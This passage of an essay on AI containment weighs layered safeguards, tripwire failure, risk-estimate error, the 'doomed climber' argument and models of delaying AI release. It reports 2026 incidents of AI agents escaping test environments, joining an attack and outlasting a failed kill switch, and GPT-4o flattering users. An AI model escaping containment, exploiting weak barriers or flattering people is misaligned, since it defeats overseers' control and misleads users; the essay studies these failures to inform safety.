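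Mathematical results from 2026 make the claim about rearrangement hard to defend. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, OpenAI had released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate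 the answers to hard problems, also with a version in Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

No book contained these proofs, so a machine could not have copied them from one. If we still call the process rearrangement, then rearrangement can produce some of the most original work in mathematics, and the word no longer describes a limit on what machines can do.

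A follower of Deutsch has better replies. People had posed both problems, and Alpöge chose the early direction of the Riemann proof. A proof can also establish that a statement is true without explaining why. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read as an explanation. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed a later version that still ran to 76,000 lines. The same abilities may also not extend to other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

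These replies show that the proofs do not establish universality, which requires the ability to explain anything at all. The proofs also do not show that the models behind them are conscious, want to be free or can reject the tasks they receive, and it is not clear what would show this. In the essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch says that what distinguishes human brains "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can. If so, people confining an AI would have no test for when it had become a person.

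The slavery argument relies on a connection between ability and personhood, which the proofs weaken. If only a universal explainer could have found the proofs, then current methods have already produced one, and Deutsch's followers are wrong about those methods. If a machine that is not a universal explainer could find them, then a machine may not have to be a person to design a weapon or outwit its guards. Confining such a machine would not enslave anyone, though it might still try to escape.

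## Whether a safeguard can stop failures nobody has listed

A barrier can sometimes stop a harm that its builders never thought of. In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), podcast host Spencer Greenberg describes a village beside a lake that has not overflowed in living memory, so nobody there has thought of protecting against a flood. A flood wall there would help whatever caused the flood.

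But lakes can kill in other ways. In August 1986, Lake Nyos in Cameroon released a huge cloud of carbon dioxide, which flowed down the surrounding valleys and suffocated about 1,700 people. Hardly anyone had known that a lake could do this. A flood wall would have been little help, but higher ground was safer because the gas is heavier than air. Villagers who had moved uphill to avoid floods would have been better protected from the gas too, even if they had never heard of the danger.

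This is a counterexample to Deutsch's claim that people can prevent a problem only if they know what to prevent. He could reply that the villagers would have been lucky, and in a way they would, since moving uphill protects against both dangers only because gas and floodwater both flow downhill. General safeguards seem to work the same way, stopping an unlisted failure when it shares the relevant feature with the failures people had in mind. Anyone who relies on them therefore has to assume something about failures they can't describe.

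### What the builder has to assume

Someone who puts an AI behind a barrier assumes that any harm must pass through the channel the barrier guards, that the barrier works as its designers predict, and that the people overseeing it will respond when something goes wrong.

The work people give an AI can cause harm that bypasses the channel being guarded. Suppose a company keeps an AI on a sealed network and has it write some of the software that runs the network. A flaw in that software could connect the network to the outside, even if the AI wrote only the program its owners asked for. A limit on scale also depends on an assumption about how harm happens, that it grows with the number of copies in use. Limiting an AI to one copy would prevent it from flooding the internet with millions of fake accounts, but one copy might be enough to design a virus.

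Barriers also fail in ways that their designers' models leave out. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about mistakes in risk estimates, mentions a search routine in Java's standard library. Programmers used it for nine years before someone found an error that appears only when the routine searches a very large list. A software barrier may likewise have a perfect record in ordinary conditions and fail in the extreme conditions it was built for. A steel wall is easier to trust because far fewer things can go wrong with it.

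A tripwire is a chain of steps, but it looks like a single safeguard, so the need for a response is easy to overlook. Suppose a detector notices trouble 95 percent of the time, staff respond quickly enough to 90 percent of alarms, and the shutdown works 90 percent of the time. The whole chain then works only about 77 percent of the time.

### Adding layers

Since any barrier can fail, engineers often use several. If three independent barriers each miss 10 percent of dangerous failures, 1 failure in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

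Now suppose that 5 percent of failures are of a kind that none of the layers was designed for, and that these always get through. If *u* is the share of unlisted failures, *q* is the share of listed failures that each layer misses, and *n* is the number of layers, then

share of failures that get through = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *q*^*n*

With three layers, the total is about 5.1 percent, about 50 times what the designers expected. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers it to 5.01 percent, and adding a hundred more could not lower it below 5 percent.

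A barrier that stops half of all failures whatever their cause looks crude beside layers that each stop 90 percent of what they were built for. Yet adding it to the original three brings the total down to about 2.5 percent. How much it helps compared with another specific layer depends on how many failures are unlisted:

| Share of failures that are unlisted | Three specific layers | Four specific layers | Three specific layers and the crude general barrier |
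|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Adding the crude barrier is better than adding another specific safeguard if more than about 1 in 1,250 failures is unlisted. The share may well be lower for a familiar machine such as a lift, in which case another specific safeguard makes more sense. Anyone's list of the ways a superintelligence could go wrong is unlikely to be that complete, which favours the crude barrier.

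However, the layers may not be independent. If the same engineers built all three, and one shared mistake disables all of them 1 percent of the time, about 1.1 percent of even the listed failures will get through. That is eleven times the 0.1 percent expected if the layers were independent.

Failures may also not arrive at random, because an AI that is trying to get out might look for weak points in its containment. If it makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5.1 percent chance of success, it has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The general barrier lowers this to about 40 percent, which is a worthwhile improvement but still far from safe. The keepers would do better to notice an early attempt and stop the AI before it makes the rest.

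Testers can estimate, though not count, the flaws they have missed by comparing what two teams find separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a barrier, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. This estimate tends to be too low because some flaws are harder to find than others. It also can't include problems that neither team could have imagined, so the method works for overlooked errors of a familiar type but not for surprises like the ozone hole.

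Some gaps in a list are easier to close. Greenberg's guest, the author Darren McKee, points out that *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published late in 2019, did not mention a pandemic. Epidemiologists had been saying for years that one would eventually come. Asking more people what worries them would reduce such omissions with little effort.

### What a wider margin would have saved at Bikini

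The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a well-known case of a calculation that left something out. On March 1, 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, they had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Radioactive fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, reaching inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew members later died.

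The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that feeds the explosion, but treated lithium-7 as almost inert, although fast neutrons make it produce tritium too. Ord and colleagues attribute most of the energy to lithium-7 and use the test as an example of experts who understood the theory but chose too narrow a model.

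This explanation appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that in modern calculations at Los Alamos, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. Scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own programs. The reaction was real and poorly understood at the time. One of the first papers on it came out on the day of the test, and by July scientists had raised their estimate of its size more than sixfold. But it can't account for a yield twice as large as expected. Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

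Castle Bravo is therefore a better example of an unlisted failure than the familiar story suggests, because experts could not correctly identify the mistake even after it had happened. Such misdiagnosis can also make repairs fail, because engineers who correct the wrong fault leave the real one in place, as the Comet's makers did when they guarded against fire.

One possible remedy is a wider safety margin. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, an official American history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), explains that the organisers already had a margin for the size of the explosion. At their request, the designers had calculated a maximum yield of about 15 megatons, which they did not expect but wanted to allow for. The organisers used this maximum to plan the protection of their staff, but used the most probable yield for property. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, set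 a still higher limit when he decided how far away aircraft should stay. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. The blast still wrecked many of the instruments and badly damaged buildings on the far side of the atoll.

A larger safety margin for the bomb's yield would not have protected the islanders from fallout. The planners considered what would happen if low-altitude winds blew toward Rongelap, one of the nearest inhabited atolls, and judged that fallout would travel too slowly to reach it. But the fallout that landed there came from the top of the cloud, high in the stratosphere. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that it would have reached the atolls even at the predicted yield. As evidence, they describe a 7-megaton test a few weeks later, whose cloud was 45 miles wide within ten minutes and not very different from Bravo's. About 665 islanders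 received excessive doses of radiation from Bravo.

An official history may be generous to the officials, but this conclusion doesn't flatter them, because it means the planners' error about fallout was more basic than failing to predict what happened inside the bomb. If they had planned everything for twice the yield, they would have saved more equipment, but to protect the islanders they would have had to move them away before the test. That would have worked at any yield and in almost any wind. A larger exclusion zone might have protected the fishermen, who were outside the declared one. AI developers face the same problem with safety margins. A company that assumes its model is twice as capable as the tests suggest is still unprotected if the harm happens in a way its engineers have dismissed.

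### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Suppose that a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full chance is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe, *A* means that the argument is sound, and P(*X* | *A*) is the chance of *X* if *A* is true. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were, the total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

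A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. From a study of medical journals, Ord and colleagues infer that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the dose.

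A safety analysis can contain a flaw that goes unnoticed for years. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, an analysis put the risk that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and stars through similar natural collisions as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean more danger.

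A very small estimate can make the problem worse by creating false confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster by making a black hole. If the reasoning behind such a figure has even one chance in a trillion of being wrong, that chance is 10^28 times larger than the figure.

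Like the argument from ruin, this reasoning is open to the objection that it forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible way for the pencil to do so, not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. For real risks, they suggest finding separate arguments that do not share assumptions. For instance, physicists argue that any black hole from the Geneva collider would decay almost at once. They add that if this is wrong and such black holes are dangerous, similar ones made by natural collisions would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

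Developers of an AI box are in a weaker position than the physicists because they have no natural experiment that has been running for billions of years. If engineers calculate that an AI has a one in a million chance of escaping, the figure mostly reflects the failures they included. Hansson's shipbuilder adds lifeboats because such calculations can leave failures out. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully allow for its own errors, but outsiders can look for them. The group recommends that a team of critics try to demonstrate the danger while another team assesses it.

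The formula also applies to very confident pessimists. If someone argues that there is a 99.9 percent chance a superintelligence would kill everyone, the possibility of a flaw in that argument probably lowers the overall probability, though the risk might still be far too high to accept.

### The escapes of 2026

Recent experience with real barriers is not encouraging. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August, the company announced stronger barriers and better monitoring. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that another model got out of its test environment on September 20 and took unauthorised actions on the internet.

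OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July escape, and it paused the training of its most capable models again after the September escape. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed on October 1 with more safeguards and no internet access for those models during training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that the company had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

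One explanation for the escapes is ordinary carelessness. OpenAI attributed the September escape to a misconfiguration, one of the most common causes of security failures. *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* (Rosenquist, 2026) suggests that AI companies are technically brilliant but not at the forefront of cybersecurity. If so, the escapes are better evidence of poor security at these companies than of the limits of containment, and the remedy is to hire experienced security engineers and listen to them. The agents' motive also seems to have been ordinary. According to Nolan, Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in after the July attack, thought OpenAI's agents were pursuing high scores and not a long-term plan.

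A gloomier explanation is that each repair covers only the gap somebody has just found. Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient, and OpenAI admitted that the second escape had exposed "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Three weeks after training resumed, Redwood and METR, another group that evaluates AI systems, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. It was good that the two groups found them, but OpenAI had resumed training with those vulnerabilities in place.

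The tools OpenAI introduced after July improved its ability to detect an escape, but they failed to stop the one in September. They were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause a model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the alert came after 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed.

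The two explanations are compatible, because almost any security failure looks like a misconfiguration once somebody has found it, whether or not anyone could have found it in advance. Two escapes are too few to decide the matter, but later findings will be more informative. If equally skilled testers find fewer new gaps each month, OpenAI is probably running out of ordinary mistakes. If they keep finding gaps at the same rate, or if new models find gaps that the testers missed, the gloomier explanation becomes more likely.

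The two escapes don't show that every barrier would fail, and neither did the proof about harm-checkers. OpenAI's test environments were not completely sealed off. A company that blocks only the connections it considers dangerous has to think of all of them. If it instead blocks everything except a few approved connections, it is protected even against routes it has overlooked, as long as the approved connections are safe and the block works. Anthropic has moved in this direction by cutting off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

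### The doomed climber

Better barriers may do harm if they only postpone failure until the AI is stronger. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue this by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cared about her would refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she fell, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

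Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse people should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

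Cappelen and his co-authors present an argument that people should not provide AI safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd, and they challenge supporters of AI safety to name the premise they reject. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous.

The third premise describes a real problem. Bostrom worried that owners who trust a box will build a more dangerous system inside it, and stronger barriers allowed OpenAI to resume training in October. In the calculation about layers, if three layers let through 5.1 percent of failures, then on average about the twentieth failure will be the first to cause harm. There is a 98 percent chance that it will be of a kind nobody listed, and by then the AI may be much more capable than at the start.

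Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that every safeguard depends on fallible "bottlenecks", such as regulators, programmers and physical switches, and OpenAI's failed shutdown is an example. They add that near-perfect safety becomes steadily harder to achieve because it requires more and more precision, while causing damage requires none. They think using AI to improve safety would not solve this. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a period when danger exceeded safety would do more damage the later it came.

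These answers show that the risk can't be zero, but failure isn't certain if the risk falls quickly enough. However, if the harm from a first failure doubled every year, a safeguard that delayed the failure from year 2 to year 5 would make the harm eight times as great. Judged by expected harm alone, the safeguard would be worth having only if it prevented the failure altogether in more than seven cases out of eight. That is a demanding standard, although the extra years of useful AI would lower it somewhat.

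**Mitigation.** Others accept that the climber will fall but want to put a net under her. They reject the second premise, because a high fall into a net may do less harm than a low one onto rock. Cappelen and his co-authors class AI containment as this kind of mitigation. They reply that mitigation faces the same bottlenecks, and that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it. Mitigation can also make the time of failure less predictable, which matters when harm grows steeply. If harm starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, a failure in year 5 does 32 units of harm, while an even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 does 130 on average.

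They concede that if someone fixed handles to the cliff, the climber would be less likely to fall and could also grab them to slow her fall, so climbing with handles might be a good idea even if she eventually fell from higher up. Whether a box is more like chalk or a handle depends on what happens after it fails. If an AI that gets through the barrier can reach everything, the barrier has mainly delayed the escape while the AI became stronger. A barrier that divides a network into compartments still limits the harm, because an escaped AI reaches only one of them.

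A third group of critics, who favour holism, would look beyond the first fall. Some hope that a serious failure would teach people more than a mild one. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, and that organisations are slow to apply what they learn. They find it naive to hope that a worse fall would end all climbing when a mild one would not, but admit they have no decisive argument against it. Other critics think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that this bet is dangerous, because a system able to cure cancer could also make a terrible virus.

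The most effective objection supposes that some catastrophe is unavoidable. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and the authorities can save only the village. If they save it, the first attack will be fifteen times larger, but fewer people will die overall. Cappelen and his co-authors accept this and agree that the overall effect is complicated in such cases. But they doubt that an AI catastrophe is so certain, and suggest that losing the village might have prompted the town to protect itself. They also warn that an AI industry with a good safety record might attract more money and reach the catastrophe sooner. The example weakens their argument more than they allow, because it shows that the size of the first failure can be a poor guide to the total harm.

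The choice between chalk and no chalk also leaves out a third option, which is to forbid the climber to go above ten feet. A height limit reduces the harm of a fall even if the fall is certain and nobody knows what will cause it. Strict limits on AI capability would work the same way if people set them low enough and could enforce them. Threshold policies are closer to chalk, because they let a company build something more powerful once it improves its safeguards.

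## Whether delay or use teaches more about unforeseen problems

A company that holds back a finished model for a year gives up a year of its benefits but may learn something in that time. Releasing the model immediately provides those benefits, and the company may also learn from whatever goes wrong. If a mistake would be ruinous, that lesson would come too late for anyone to use. The choice is harder when people can survive the mistakes, and economists have studied versions of it for half a century.

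### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that waits a year can still build, but once it builds, it cannot bring the wilderness back. If people will know more next year about what the land is worth, the government can make full use of that knowledge only if it has waited. Waiting therefore has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

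Suppose that a company has an AI that would yield 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that the AI has a hidden flaw, and releasing a flawed AI would bring a net loss of 200. Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2

so never releasing it, which is worth 0, would be slightly better. The company could also study the AI for one period and release it in the second unless the study finds the flaw. If the study were sure to find it, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. If the study had no chance of finding it, waiting would be worth 9 − 20, or −11, because the company would release the same AI one period later, having learned nothing. If *p* is the chance that the study finds a flaw that is there, then

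value of waiting = 20*p* − 11

| Chance of finding the flaw | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −11 | Never release |
| 45% | −2 | Never release |
| 50% | −1 | Never release |
| 55% | 0 | Wait or never release |
| 80% | 5 | Wait |
| 100% | 9 | Wait |

Waiting is better than releasing immediately if the study has more than a 45 percent chance of finding the flaw, but it is better than never releasing only if that chance is above 55 percent. At 50 percent, a company would do better to wait than to release now, but would still expect to do worse than if it never released.

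The answer changes if the company can repair the flaw after release. If repair cut the net loss to 20, releasing now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20, or 16. Waiting for even a perfect study would be worth less, because the company would lose a whole period's benefit.

Nobody can say what *p* is for an unknown problem. Testers are good at finding the kinds of flaw they have designed tests for, and may stumble on others, but they presumably have a much lower chance of finding a flaw that nobody has described. This favours Deutsch's side when people can repair the damage, but it favours a ban when they can't, because passing a useless test doesn't justify a release.

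The original argument also depends on information arriving with time, whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If people can learn only by releasing the AI, waiting loses its special value, but a small release may be a useful substitute. Suppose the company releases the AI to 5 percent of its users in the first period, benefits and harm both shrink in proportion, and this is enough use to expose the flaw. The plan is then worth 0.9 × 10.5 − 0.1 × 10, or 8.45, nearly as much as a perfect study. If a single user could cause the whole loss of 200, the same plan would be worth −10.55.

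### Learning from time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models AI on the assumption that how fast people learn about its risks doesn't depend on how widely they use it. Each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology whose output grows faster than the old one's. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case it damages every sector that has adopted it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. People initially think a disaster is 20 percent likely. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. By these figures, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

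In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to let the sectors with the least potential for damage adopt a new technology first and the others later. In their example, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it after a disaster, and the old technology grows at 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its power. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

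These results depend on the model's odd assumption that 20 quiet years are equally reassuring whether everyone has used the technology or nobody has. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this mainly as a simplification. They add that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in full use, but accept that early adoption might help people learn.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes learning depend on use and gets a very different answer. There are again two periods. The more widely people use the AI in the first, the more likely they are to notice any harm it does. With no use they learn nothing, and with full use they are certain to find out. If they can give the AI up again afterwards, they should adopt it fully at once as long as

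probability of harm < (1 + *δ*)*b* ÷ (*d* + *δb*)

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage per period if the AI is harmful, and *δ* is the weight people give to the second period. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own steps lead to a plus.) For example, let the benefit be 10, the damage 50, and both periods equally important. People who could learn nothing should adopt the AI only if the probability of harm is below 20 percent. If they can learn from use, the limit rises to 33 percent. At 30 percent they would expect to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7 in the second, because they would stop if the harm appeared.

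When people can't give the AI up again, the chance to learn should make optimists start with less use and pessimists start with more. With the same numbers and a 15 percent probability of harm, people should adopt the AI fully if they can't learn anything, but begin at about 70 percent of full use if they can. At 22 percent, they should refuse the AI if they can't learn anything, but begin at about 44 percent if they can. So even an irreversible technology may be worth trying on a limited scale because of what people would learn from it.

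Gans deals mainly with harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which resemble those of earlier technologies. He thinks laboratory tests work well when the same process operates inside and outside the laboratory, but badly when people change their behaviour in response to the AI. A social media recommendation algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but have wide effects once millions of people use it. In his Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans concludes that society should run more small experiments while it can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

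The model's weak point is its assumption that full use reveals every harm within one period. People used CFCs for some forty years without learning from that use that the gases could damage the ozone layer. Chemists worked that out from what they knew about the gases and the upper atmosphere. Use reveals harms that people can see and trace to a cause, but an unforeseen harm may be neither visible nor traceable.

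### Models that include extinction

Both of these models assume that people survive the damage. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number that is usually at least 1. If the number is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't start in either case.

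Longer lives are worth more risk than higher incomes, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. In Jones's second model, the danger comes all at once, when people first adopt the AI. With the coefficient of relative risk aversion set at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for growth alone, and up to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate.

These models treat the risk as known and fixed, with nothing left to learn about it, so they can help decide whether to use AI but not whether to wait first. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best if safety work can lower the risk in the meantime. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to cover such pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a programming error in the original calculations and showed that a pause is best in some cases they had missed.

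Jones treats doing without AI as carrying no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question whether stopping progress is ever that safe. If the existence of nuclear weapons creates some danger every year, a world that stopped all progress today would face that danger for ever, and disaster would eventually be certain. Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes them richer, and richer people are willing to give up more income for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect risk to rise and then fall as technology advances. In one of their examples, jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent. In the 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and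 may easily be high".

That argument concerns danger from technologies people already have. If inventing new ones is also dangerous, the effect of speed is less clear. Suppose doubling the speed of development multiplies the danger at any moment by 2^*z*. A given stretch of progress also takes half as long, so the total risk over that stretch is multiplied by 2^(*z* − 1), if policy stays the same. When *z* is 0, doubling the speed halves the total risk. When *z* is 1, it makes no difference, as in Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds of each pull. When *z* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

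For unforeseen problems in AI, *z* could easily be above 1. People need time to notice a model's faults before they build the next one, so when models follow each other faster, more of them go ahead with undiscovered faults. Hammond's forecast of a large improvement every day is an extreme case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make no claim about AI in particular, and they accept that acceleration may raise the risk if governments respond badly. Their strongest results assume that society always chooses the best possible safety policy, which is a lot to expect of governments facing a danger that nobody has described.

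### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their expected lives as long as the chance of superintelligence killing everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

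People can also launch later. In this model, about 2.5 percent of them die in each year of waiting, so a delay is worthwhile only while safety research lowers the risk fast enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 percent, another year's work would have to reduce it by about two percentage points. Very slow progress in safety is therefore a reason to launch early, unless the risk is extremely high.

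Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once the real system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of its weaker predecessors, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to help with the research. He expects this "safety windfall" to bring very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for perhaps another year. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thinks that researchers learn most from a pause when models are close to the dangerous level.

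This plan lets people learn without simply delaying or releasing the system to the public, but it requires them to run the finished system without losing control of it. The box therefore has to hold during the windfall, when the system inside is most capable.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which let people launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He assumes that a system with a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 percent of the time. Such a system would pass five tests in a row about a third of the time, so the tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't distinguish moderate risks from small ones. The model may be too optimistic about unknown problems, because a dangerous system could pass every test if no tester had thought of the way it was dangerous.

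The decision to leave out future generations matters even more. If they count, extinction would destroy far more than the 40 years that each living person would lose, and a long delay becomes much easier to justify. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom says he had also meant to analyse that view, and that any final judgement would depend on other important factors too. Häggström, replying on his blog at 58, says he finds the position that AI should be accelerated in present circumstances "abhorrent". He is old enough to gain from an early launch by Bostrom's reckoning, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

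### What ChatGPT's users revealed

All these modellers have to make assumptions about how people discover AI's faults. A few recent cases are documented well enough to show where people found such faults.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks didn't prevent this.

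OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality on standard sets of questions. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, though they also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Staff had spent time talking to the model, and a small number of customers had tried it. The test results generally looked good, and the customers seemed to like the new version. None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the figures and released it.

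OpenAI completed the release on Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days.

Sycophancy was not strictly an unknown problem, so this is a less clear win for learning from use than it appears. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk for some time, but that knowledge had not reached the people who wrote the release tests. Use did reveal something newer about the customers. OpenAI said that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and no laboratory could easily have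 discovered what they had all come to use it for. Gans's model fits this discovery about customers well.

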